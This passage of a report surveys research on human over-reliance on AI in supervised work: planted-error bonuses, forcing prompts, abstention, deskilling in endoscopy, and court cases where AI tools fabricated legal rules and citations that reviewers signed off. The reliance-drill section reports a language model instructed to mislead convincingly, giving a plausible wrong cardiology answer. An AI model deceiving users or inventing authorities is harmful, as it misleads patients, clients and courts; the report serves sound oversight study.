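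An organisation that plants errors controls how common they are and already knows the right answers. Yin and colleagues propose making the AI give a wrong answer on a small random share of tasks and paying workers a bonus for each one they correct. If the firm plants errors in 5 per cent of items, the reviewer in the example needs a bonus of just over 500, however rare natural errors become. This costs the firm about 20 per item, whereas paying for accuracy alone would cost 2,500.

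Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulations, which assumed that workers respond to pay as the model predicts. In tests on survey and protein data, the full method needed roughly 80 and 70 per cent less money than the alternatives to reach the same statistical precision. Some of that saving may have come from choosing more carefully which items to label.

In a three-party workflow, the AI's output passes through a junior before it reaches the reviewer. If a hospital plants errors in that output, juniors may remove the obvious ones first. If it plants errors in the juniors' finished drafts, reviewers may blame the juniors. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real past AI mistakes, and those that have already fooled a junior would suit this workflow best. With such cases, the hypothetical department's test would not have overstated its reviewer's catch rate.

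The hospital would have to remove every planted error before anyone treated a patient based on it. It would also have to count how often reviewers overturned correct work, because a bonus for finding errors gives them a reason to do so.

### Naming who checks what

If people make less effort because someone else is also responsible, making one person answerable for each check should help. The 2018 experiment supports this, but it restored people's effort by leading them to expect feedback on their own performance. An instruction alone did little for the crews in simulated flights. A sign-off rule like the one reported at Amazon identifies who approved a change, but it gives that person no feedback on errors that nobody discovers.

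Adding more signatures could make review less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which social loafing makes people about 15 per cent less reliable with each person added. In this calculation, teams of two or three are still more reliable than one person working alone, but larger teams are less reliable.

A hospital could instead give the two doctors different jobs. The resident might be responsible for checking every mark the fracture tool made, and the attending for searching the areas it left unmarked. Neither could then assume that the other had already checked their part. The hospital would still need to tell each doctor how often they were right, using cases where it knows the answer from random deep checks or planted errors.

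## Reducing reliance at the source and training future reviewers

If the attending spots the crack in the wrist X-ray and corrects the report, the patient gets the right treatment, but the resident may never hear about the correction. A resident who doesn't hear about it will probably dismiss the next faint line that the tool leaves unmarked too. Juniors in the invented department accept 60 per cent of wrong advice, and catching more of those errors in review won't lower that figure. To lower it, the department has to change what happens while juniors use the tool, or get the reviewer's corrections back to them.

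### Questions that make the junior stop

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step in software that makes people think before they can continue. In some versions, users give their own answer before seeing the AI's, with the mixed results described earlier. In others, they answer questions about the AI's work.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions of this kind with 214 people doing writing tasks. For each task, an AI produced a draft and a plan of the steps it would follow. Before judging whether the draft was ready, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions. Another answered questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, a third answered both sets, and a fourth answered none.

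The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Asking both sets brought no further benefit and may have done harm. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so an organisation that chose its prompts by surveying staff could easily pick the less effective kind.

Questions about assumptions are well suited to catching errors that can't be seen in any single line of the output. In the hiring-test problem, someone who had to write down the assumptions behind the agent's plan might have noticed that it required a record of who had left. But the participants in this experiment saw the questions in only one session. A resident who sees the same question forty times a day may soon answer it without thinking.

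Forcing prompts have also failed outright. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three different prompts failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Perhaps stopping to think helps less when there is nothing to check the advice against. Ghosh and colleagues also note that in earlier research, the prompts that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating.

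### Explanations that are cheap to check

People often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a point in favour of the AI's answer, as the tutors did with GPT-4's verdicts. This weakens the benefit explanations have in theory, which is that a junior can spot a bad reason more easily than a bad answer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which explanations also made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. These people were no more accurate than those who saw only the answer and the AI's confidence in it.

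The effort of checking may explain why some explanations, such as the heatmaps in Milan, work and others don't. Across five studies with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The court-file quotations that the law students used meet this condition. A paragraph of diagnostic reasoning usually doesn't, because a resident has to work through the whole case to know whether the reasoning is sound.

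Sources may do better than explanations for the same reason. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while sources encouraged people to accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones. But sources are not a reliable safeguard, since the dermatology physicians described earlier often gave up correct answers when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one.

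### Arguing both sides

Software can also give the junior reasons to think the AI is wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calls these counter-explanations and proposes showing them only when a person's trust in the AI is high, so that people who already doubt it don't start rejecting good advice.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, so a person who has heard that an AI is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it.

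In the first of the two studies, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it got exactly one of each person's four questions wrong. Half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before questioning it.

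Accuracy rose from 55 per cent to 71 per cent after people had talked to the model, but the model alone scored 75 per cent, so people would have scored higher by copying its answers. Those who read both arguments scored 73 per cent and the others 69 per cent. This difference was not significant, but those who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. These made up only a quarter of the questions, so if the arguments made no difference to the rest, the 4-point gap overall would mean a 16-point gap on the questions that the model got wrong.

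The arguments seem to have weakened the model's influence in general. On average, people who read them roughly tripled the odds they gave the model's answer, while the others raised those odds fivefold. The researchers had not planned the analysis of the questions the model got wrong, so it should be repeated. The people who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers, even though they got slightly more answers right.

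Questioning the model did not reliably expose its mistakes. Participants ended with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40, or about a fifth of the 192, participants noticed contradictions in the model's responses or pieced the answer together from them.

In the second study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and could research them online. One group also got guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research, which gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This is a problem for organisations that only tell juniors to check the AI's answers, because someone who searches for support for a plausible answer will often find it. The participants were not professionals and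 the questions were chosen to be outside their knowledge, so they resemble juniors in their first weeks more than experienced ones.

### Withholding doubtful advice

Some AI systems withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, so that juniors can't accept them. Researchers call this *abstention* or selective prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested it with 259 American clinicians, who had a median of five years in practice. Each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath with three common causes, which can occur together and need different treatments.

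The clinicians handled the first three cases without AI. For the other six, one group saw the AI's estimate for every cause, while for the other group the researchers replaced the wrong estimates with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the decisions where the AI's estimate was wrong or withheld, and the same decisions made without AI.

| | No AI | Wrong estimate shown | Estimate withheld |
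|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the estimates prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians failed to give needed treatments as often as when they saw a wrong estimate. All of them had ticked a box confirming that a withheld estimate did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken a missing estimate to mean the condition was absent, as the resident did with the unmarked wrist. Others may have focused on the causes for which the AI showed an estimate.

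Familiarity with decision-support tools may reduce over-reliance. When the AI abstained, the rate of missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 13 points among the others. The experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, so their experience with the tools may not explain the difference.

A real system would probably do worse than the one in this experiment. The researchers knew the right diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong estimate, along with a few right ones. A working tool has to estimate which of its outputs are wrong, and it would still show wrong outputs to which it assigned high confidence.

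Abstention may also change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal-finance decisions. One group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it gave them no advice on two of the first six decisions. The other group got advice on all six. On the last two decisions, everyone got advice by the same rules.

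| Share of recommendations accepted | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The rise among the self-rated experts was large, but the fall among the others was not statistically significant. Because the advice was always sound, the experiment did not test over-reliance. In a workplace, the same openness would also apply to any wrong advice the system failed to withhold.

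The comparison was also not quite neutral. On the two decisions where the selective AI abstained, the other AI told people to choose a particular good option even if they had already chosen an equally good one. This may have annoyed confident people, in which case the selective AI benefited from being less annoying. Neither experiment included a reviewer, who would need to know when the AI had abstained to distinguish a junior's own judgement from an accepted suggestion.

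### Teaching the tool's known failures

Suppose that 60 of the AI tool's 100 mistakes in the invented department fall within a recognisable group of 150 cases, such as X-rays of wrists with old, healed fractures. The tool is then wrong in 40 per cent of that group, compared with 10 per cent of all 1,000 cases. A junior who knows about the group can read those 150 cases without the tool, whereas one who knows only that the tool is sometimes wrong has to be suspicious of all 1,000.

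General training in AI's weaknesses has a poor record by comparison. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores by 14 points. The mammogram readers who corrected so many of the AI's errors had all received a page on its common failures, so nobody knows how much the page contributed. Such a page also goes out of date whenever the vendor changes the model.

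Juniors could instead learn from the AI's mistakes, but people may generalise too much from them. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people make diagrams with an AI that was wrong 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the time. People who saw more errors used the AI less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, although a failure on an easy task might seem more alarming. Using a tool less prevents some over-reliance, but it also means missing some good advice.

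*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes simulated cases with deliberately wrong AI recommendations. It also proposes a "diagnostic time-out", a pause to reconsider when the AI's output conflicts with what the clinician finds at the bedside. However, a clinician who relies too heavily on the AI may never notice the conflict that is supposed to trigger the time-out.

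### Reliance drills

Hunter and colleagues propose moving the planted errors from the classroom into ordinary work. In a *reliance drill*, an organisation secretly makes an AI tool give wrong advice and checks whether its staff notice. They compare this to the fake scam emails companies send to test employees. They report no trial of the idea.

Errors for a drill are easy to produce. In one example, the researchers told a language model to mislead its user convincingly, then asked it which heart condition causes wide splitting of the second heart sound. It answered aortic stenosis, a narrowed valve, and gave a plausible explanation. Without the instruction to mislead, the model usually gives the correct answer, which is atrial septal defect, a hole between the heart's upper chambers.

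The organisation first decides which errors to plant. They should be serious enough to matter but not so obvious that anyone would catch them. An unannounced drill during normal work shows how people really behave, but someone must be able to stop it before the wrong advice does harm. Hunter and colleagues suggest timing drills to avoid emergencies and letting some doctors suspend them. For nuclear command, they would run drills only in a separate training environment. Afterwards, the organisation undoes any damage and explains the exercise to the people it tested. Those who missed the errors get a warning at first and a training course if the problem continues.

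The side effects to watch for are that staff may become anxious about being tricked, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor.

The proposed pass mark also needs work. A person passes by reporting every planted mistake, so a junior who rejects everything the AI says would pass. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that a test of AI use must measure whether people leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors, so a drill should score both. The pass mark is also harsh, because a junior who catches 70 per cent of wrong advice would report all four planted errors only 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). One drill is therefore weak evidence about one person, but results pooled across a whole department would be much more informative.

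A failed drill also doesn't show over-reliance as Hunter and colleagues define it, which requires that the person would have done better alone. To test this, the department would have to give the same junior similar cases without the tool. If juniors miss the same problems unaided, they need training in the subject more than lessons about AI.

In a three-party workflow, a hospital could let errors that juniors miss continue to the reviewer, but stop them before they reach a patient. It would then know how often juniors accept errors and how often the reviewer catches the same errors.

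### Getting corrections back to the junior

Reviewers' corrections already provide a record of real mistakes, but juniors can learn from it only if they see it. A resident who sees that the attending changed a report to "fracture" learns only that something was wrong. To do better next time, the resident needs to know which line the attending saw, why it was a fracture and not a shadow, and that the AI tool tends to miss this kind of fracture. Busy attendings often have no time to explain.

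Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, tried to automate the explanation. They collected residents' draft reports on breast scans from one American health system, along with the attendings' final versions. GPT-4o compared 5,000 randomly chosen pairs and listed the most common problems. By its count, 35 per cent involved unclear descriptions, 32 per cent inconsistent terminology and 28 per cent the omission of a key finding. Most of what residents could learn from the attendings' edits was therefore about wording, though the omissions matter more to patients.

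The researchers then had GPT-4o check 100 other pairs for three kinds of error: findings the resident had left out or added, misused technical terms, and a final assessment that didn't fit the resident's own description. GPT-4o explained each judgement. Four attendings and four residents first judged the same pairs, then saw GPT-4o's feedback and rated it.

| Type of error | GPT-4o agreed with most attendings | Residents rated feedback helpful | Attendings rated feedback helpful |
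|---|---|---|---|
| Findings left out or added | 90.5% | 89.8% | 87.8% |
| Technical terms | 78.3% | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Assessment that didn't fit the description | 90.4% | 92.0% | 87.0% |

These ratings are good, but the study did not test whether residents who received the feedback wrote better reports or missed fewer cancers. The residents were also rating feedback on sample reports, and might rate criticism of their own reports less favorably.

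As in the Cleveland fracture study, the attending's report counted as correct, so if an attending wrongly deleted a real finding, the system would teach the resident that reporting it was a mistake. GPT-4o also received only text, so a resident could learn from its feedback that the attending had added a mass, but not how to see the mass on the image. Residents might also over-rely on the feedback, since it comes from a fluent AI and is usually right.

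To reduce over-reliance, the comparison would need to include the AI tool's original output as a third document. A resident could then learn which errors came from accepting the tool's advice and which were their own.

### Do juniors who lean on AI become able reviewers?

Today's juniors will eventually review other people's work, and they may learn less if an AI does the work juniors used to practise on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a randomised trial on this question in 2026. It recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, to build two features with Trio, a programming library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

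The engineers with AI scored 50 per cent on average, and the others scored 67 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not significant. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can identify and explain what is wrong with a piece of code. Debugging is the skill in the quiz closest to reviewing.

Within the AI group, scores varied a great deal with how people used the assistant.

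| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |

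The engineers chose these approaches themselves, so those who asked good questions may simply have been better engineers, and the groups of two to seven people were too small to support firm conclusions. The main result is more reliable because the researchers assigned access to the assistant at random. But the engineers took the quiz minutes after the task and had been urged to work quickly. Someone who uses Trio at work every day might catch up within a week, or might keep handing the work to the assistant and never learn Trio.

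Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, found no significant loss from access to AI. They had 704 British adults practise fractions, most of them with an AI assistant, and then take a test without it. Those who had practised with the ordinary assistant scored 62 per cent and those without AI 65 per cent. The assistant gave a full answer only when asked, and fewer than 40 per cent of those with the ordinary version ever asked. This suggests that the effect of AI access depends a lot on how easily users can get finished work from the tool.

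The same experiment tested two ways to discourage people from asking for full answers. After each problem, some participants got a short message about how much of the work the assistant had done and what that meant for their practice. Others earned fewer points if they asked for more help.

| Practice with | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
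| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and messages | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, messages and points | 10% | 64% |

The messages reduced requests for full answers and raised test scores, while the points had no significant effect on either. The points led people to use the assistant less overall, as the freelancers in Almog's experiment used AI less when others could see it. The evidence that the messages worked is modest, because the researchers used one-sided tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction. Both results would narrowly miss significance on the more common two-sided test. People who got the messages also scored about the same as those who practised without AI, so the messages may have prevented a small loss without producing a gain.

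Reviewers need to know things that the AI gets wrong. Recchia and colleagues re-analysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that the people's success probably owed much to knowledge the model lacked. A senior professional who learned the job mainly from an AI would have less of that knowledge and would be more likely to share the AI's blind spots.

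An organisation may not be able to tell from juniors' work whether they are learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) points out that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output while only one of them is learning. Yao followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to supervised contests that ban AI. The patterns were consistent with these contests admitting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it to replace practice. Yao did not assign anyone to either style of AI use, but the study makes a reasonable case for testing juniors without AI before they start to review others.

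### Skill loss in endoscopists

Experienced people could also lose skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and an AI tool can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had the tool, while they used it and after it was taken away.

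| Doctors | What counted as a detection | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | An adenoma, a growth that can become cancer | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | A polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points in detection in the Polish study was statistically significant, and detection matters to patients. But the researchers did not assign the AI at random and the periods they compared were short, so the patients may have differed between periods, or detection may have changed with the season.

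In Norway, neither group's unaided detection rate changed significantly. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool, but the gain did not clearly last. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after losing the tool, so the trial could have missed a moderate change in either direction. The inexperienced doctors had also gained about 17 months of experience by then, so one might have expected them to improve anyway.

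Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could be temporary and fade once doctors stop using the tool. If so, it could persist at a hospital that keeps its tool, since its doctors would still be using AI, as the Polish doctors were. But they also cite a three-year study in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced.

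Forecasts that whole professions will run out of competent reviewers go well beyond these measurements. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which takes the worry seriously, says current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Controlled experiments measure what people learn, but only in small groups, while records of AI use cover millions of people but don't show what they learned. None of the studies above followed juniors until they became reviewers. A hospital could start to fill that gap by giving residents a few cases without AI every few months and comparing their scores with those of earlier residents at the same stage.

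## Senior sign-off in law, medicine, auditing and software

Payers, regulators and courts have rules about whether an attending reviews residents' work, so a hospital has much less choice about that review than about running reliance drills or testing residents without AI. Some review rules require the reviewer to look at particular evidence, such as the X-ray itself. Others require only that a senior person approve the work, which that person can do without reading it.

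| Field | Who must review | What they must look at | Who answers for an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings, United States | The lawyer who signs | Enough to make a reasonable inquiry into the law | The signer, and often the firm |
| Court filings, England and Wales | Any lawyer who relies on the research | An authoritative source, such as the official text of a law | The lawyer who relied on it and the supervising solicitor |
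| Radiology in American teaching hospitals, for Medicare payment | The attending | The image and the resident's interpretation | The attending and the hospital |
| Audits of companies listed in the United States | The partner in charge, with help from senior staff, and a reviewer from outside the team | The record of the work and whether it supports the conclusion | The partner and the firm |
| Software | Whoever the company names | Usually whatever the reviewer chooses | The company |
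| Remote biometric identification, European Union | At least two people | The match, each separately | The organisation using the system |

### Reasonable efforts and the duty of the signer

American lawyers work under state rules, most of which follow the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template from the American Bar Association (ABA). Rule 5.1 requires partners and managers to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that all the firm's lawyers follow the rules, according to the ABA Journal's *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations*. A lawyer who directly supervises another has a similar duty towards that person.

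The standard in Rule 5.1 applies to how a firm supervises people, not to each document they produce, and the rule does not require a senior to read any of the cases a junior cites. Reasonable supervision depends on the firm, so occasional review may be enough in a small practice of experienced lawyers. A partner who trains juniors, forbids unchecked AI research and reads a sample of their work could meet the standard even if an invented case reaches a judge. Supervisors are responsible for a junior's breach only if they ordered or knowingly approved it, or if they learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing.

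Signing a court filing creates the stricter duty. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. The Supreme Court has called this duty personal and nondelegable, so a senior lawyer who signs a junior's brief is responsible for its citations.

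A Massachusetts state court took a similar view in *Smith v. Farwell* (2024). According to the ABA Journal, a lawyer in the case filed memoranda that relied on fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted knowing little about AI and blamed an associate and two recent graduates who had not yet passed the bar exam. The judge accepted that the lawyer was sorry but imposed a $2,000 penalty.

Leslie Levin, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, told the journal that a lawyer generally can't tell from a brief whether AI was involved. But a reviewer can catch invented cases without knowing this, by checking the citations. Lucian Pera, a lawyer in Memphis, recalled an early employer who pulled every cited case from the library to check associates' work.

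### Two approvals of a rule that did not exist

In March 2026 a judge in London asked the law firm Pinsent Masons what power the court had to release an insolvency practitioner from liability. The firm had applied to transfer the practitioner's cases to someone else, and its draft order included the release. The judge could see a power to grant it for companies in administration, but not for those in liquidation. The firm replied by quoting a rule that gave the court this power, but the actual rule with that number deals with who may make an application.

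The High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails, messages and 59 pages of AI chats. A recently qualified associate put the judge's question to an AI tool that the firm was piloting, and the tool made up the wording. The junior associate sent that wording to a senior associate without mentioning AI. Ten days later, the junior associate had the tool draft a letter to the court, and the draft went to the senior associate and the partner in charge, who had more than 25 years' experience.

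| Time on 30 March | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly after noon | The junior sends the draft letter to both reviewers |
| 1.10 pm | The partner replies that it looks "good to go" |
| 2.10 pm | The senior associate says it is "fine" |
| 2.27 pm | The junior asks the AI for the rule's exact wording, and the answer recommends checking the official text |
| 2.42 pm | The AI's last message again recommends checking, which it says would take a few minutes |
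| 2.51 pm | The junior sends the letter to the court |

The senior associate was in an unusually good position to catch the error because she had looked for this power before and correctly concluded that there was none. She abandoned that conclusion because she thought the junior had found something she had missed. She then gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already approved it. The partner had taken the quotation at face value, so nobody had checked it.

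The judge found the problem by looking up the rule on the government's legislation website and in a textbook, then searching the rest of the rules for the quoted phrases, checks that any of the three lawyers could have done.

When the court asked where the words came from, the firm's second letter made matters worse. The senior associate asked the junior about the source and said the letter had to state if the wording was a summary. Her question had suggested an innocent explanation, and the junior accepted it. The junior then pasted the senior associate's instructions into the AI tool, which produced a justification to fit them. This time the senior associate checked the provisions the letter cited. She was confused about why one of them was there but approved the letter anyway, and the partner never saw it.

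The firm's AI policy already required a qualified person to check all AI-assisted client work "in the usual way", which in this case meant trusting a colleague's quotation. Neither reviewer knew that the junior had used AI. The judge thought the first letter would probably not have gone out in that form if the junior had told the reviewers about the tool's warnings.

The judge heard no cross-examination and had no statement from the junior, so made no final findings of fact. The judge publicly criticised the firm and named both reviewers but not the junior. The firm had already referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales.

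### What English courts expect of supervisors

The reviewers had neglected a duty that was already clear. In June 2025, the High Court said in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, whether they did the research themselves or are relying on someone else's. It compared the latter to relying on a trainee's work. Solicitors also remain accountable under their professional code for work that others do on their behalf.

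This requires a real check because it specifies what to compare the work with. A lawyer who reads a draft closely, finds it persuasive and signs it without making that comparison has not complied.

The case concerned a homeless man's claim against a London council. A pupil barrister, still in training, wrote and signed legal arguments that cited five cases that do not exist. The law centre that instructed her did not normally check barristers' citations and did not check these. The council's solicitor looked for the cases and could not find them.

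The barrister denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have used AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The High Court saw two possibilities, that she had deliberately included fake cases or that she had used AI and her denial was untrue, but it did not decide between them. It chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because those proceedings could not address possible failings by the people who had trained and supervised her. She said nobody had checked her written work during the second half of her training, but her chambers disputed this.

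The law centre's solicitor failed again after the council complained. The barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the fake cases as "cosmetic errors". She said she was still learning and asked for someone to review the draft. The solicitor only changed "me" and "I" to "we". The earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, and the High Court referred both the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators. It cleared the paralegal who had passed messages between them.

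In a companion case that involved no junior, a client claiming £89.4 million used AI and other online tools for legal research. His solicitor, who was in the position of expert reviewer, copied the results into a witness statement without checking them. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist.

The High Court also said that guidance alone had not been enough. It told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure that lawyers follow these duties, and warned that it would ask at future hearings whether they had done so.

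The Upper Tribunal later applied the same approach to a supervisor in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). One of the cases involved false citations from a Birmingham immigration firm. According to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*, the firm's senior solicitor said that a part-time trainee had drafted the document using sources that included an outdated precedent and blogs. The Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* (2026) reports that the senior solicitor had signed the claim form and now faces an investigation. According to Gatehouse Chambers' *AI hallucinations and professional liability*, the tribunal's position is that whoever delegates the work must ensure that it is accurate and that juniors know the dangers of using non-specialist AI for legal research.

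The Law Gazette reports that lawyers who apply for judicial review in that tribunal must now also sign a statement that the authorities they cite exist. This is better than a general signature because it covers a specific fact that the signer can verify. It does not cover whether a real case supports the argument, and many of the citations in the £89.4 million claim were to real cases that did not support the argument made. A lawyer can also sign the statement carelessly, although a false statement of truth makes it harder to blame a trainee afterwards.

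*Inside the growing judgement gap*, an opinion piece in Solicitors Journal, counts 64 British cases of confirmed or suspected AI fabrications in court filings. In the cases above, an opponent or the court found the errors. Fabrications that a supervisor catches never lead to a judgment, so court records can't be used to measure how often supervisors succeed.

### When the senior used the AI

Senior reviewers can also introduce errors, as a senior lawyer did in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. Most sign-off rules are instead based on the assumption that errors start with the junior and that the senior removes them.

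In May 2025, a lawyer at Butler Snow, the firm defending a former head of Alabama's prisons, drafted two motions about the exchange of evidence and sent them to two supervisors. One supervisor, a partner and assistant leader of the practice group, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points and added the results without checking them. The drafter checked the changes for grammar and typos, then signed and filed both motions. He told the court that he did not normally check citations his supervisors had added.

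The other supervisor, who led the practice group, did not read the first motion. He scanned mainly the facts and headings of the second, because his colleague had already reviewed it, and replied within about fifteen minutes of receiving it. The prisoner's lawyers then found five false citations across the two motions.

When a reviewer adds new material, someone else has to check it. In this case that person was the drafter, whose job was to carry out the supervisors' changes. The practice leader said that he would not have expected the drafter to check a senior lawyer's citations. Butler Snow told the court that the firm needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify whatever they sign, even when a senior lawyer has sent it to them. The rule is sound, but it requires the lawyers with the least authority to question their most senior colleagues.

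The drafter also had little reason to expect an error. Butler Snow hired another firm, whose 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented ones. Anyone checking every citation from the Butler Snow lawyers would have gone through hundreds for each invented one.

The US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama punished all three lawyers, including the two who had not known ChatGPT was used. It publicly reprimanded them, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. The court had to rely on its general power to discipline lawyers, because Rule 11 does not apply to this type of motion and the state's rule on honesty towards courts forbids only knowing falsehoods. It could use that power only against conduct equivalent to bad faith, and the judge held that signing or approving motions without trying to verify them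 met that standard.

The court did not punish the firm, Butler Snow, because it had warned its lawyers about AI since 2023 and required written permission, with full checks, before they used it for research. This policy protected the firm even though it had failed to stop the partner. If other courts follow this reasoning, firms will have a strong incentive to write policies but a weaker one to check whether their lawyers follow them. Butler Snow also made a more useful promise, to have someone confirm before each filing that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant.

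### Attending sign-off and the jury

Medicare's billing rule requires the attending to look at the image as well as the resident's draft. The usual proof is the attending's own statement in the record that they did so. The rule sets no minimum for how carefully to look, so an attending who glances at a wrist X-ray for two seconds can truthfully write that statement.

Under the standard of care in malpractice law, an attending must also use the skill and care that radiologists ordinarily use, and a jury may have to decide whether they did. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects that decision by asking 282 adults to judge an invented lawsuit, as described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). In the lawsuit, a patient arrived at hospital with signs of a stroke, and doctors needed a scan to rule out bleeding in the brain before giving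 a drug that can make bleeding worse. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered permanent brain damage.

| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| The radiologist read it without AI, then again with the AI's result | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

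The error, the warning and the injury were the same in both versions. The radiologist who read the scan twice had, if anything, a better chance to get it right. The jurors seem to have credited that radiologist for forming an independent judgement first, or perhaps just for the extra effort. The lower figure was close to the researchers' finding for cases without any AI.

In the experiment, "double read" means one doctor looking twice, so the results do not show that an attending's sign-off reduces a resident's liability, or the reverse. The jurors also answered online without discussing the case, and the radiologist's mistake was rejecting correct AI advice. Nobody knows whether reading twice would reduce blame when the AI misses something and the doctor accepts its result.

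The same team also found that people were less likely to blame a radiologist for a wrong reading if the AI had made the same mistake. They blamed a radiologist more for missing something the AI had flagged than for missing it with no AI involved. If real juries think this way, an attending radiologist who signs "no fracture" takes a smaller legal risk when the AI has also flagged nothing, and has a reason to accept the AI's flags even when they look wrong.

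Jurors judged radiologists who had wrongly disagreed with the AI less harshly when told how often it makes mistakes. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes hospitals' choice as a trade-off between reading time and legal risk that each practice must settle for itself. Double reading could protect a hospital legally without making its patients safer, because the evidence that doctors are more accurate when they answer before seeing the AI's output is mixed.

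### The audit file

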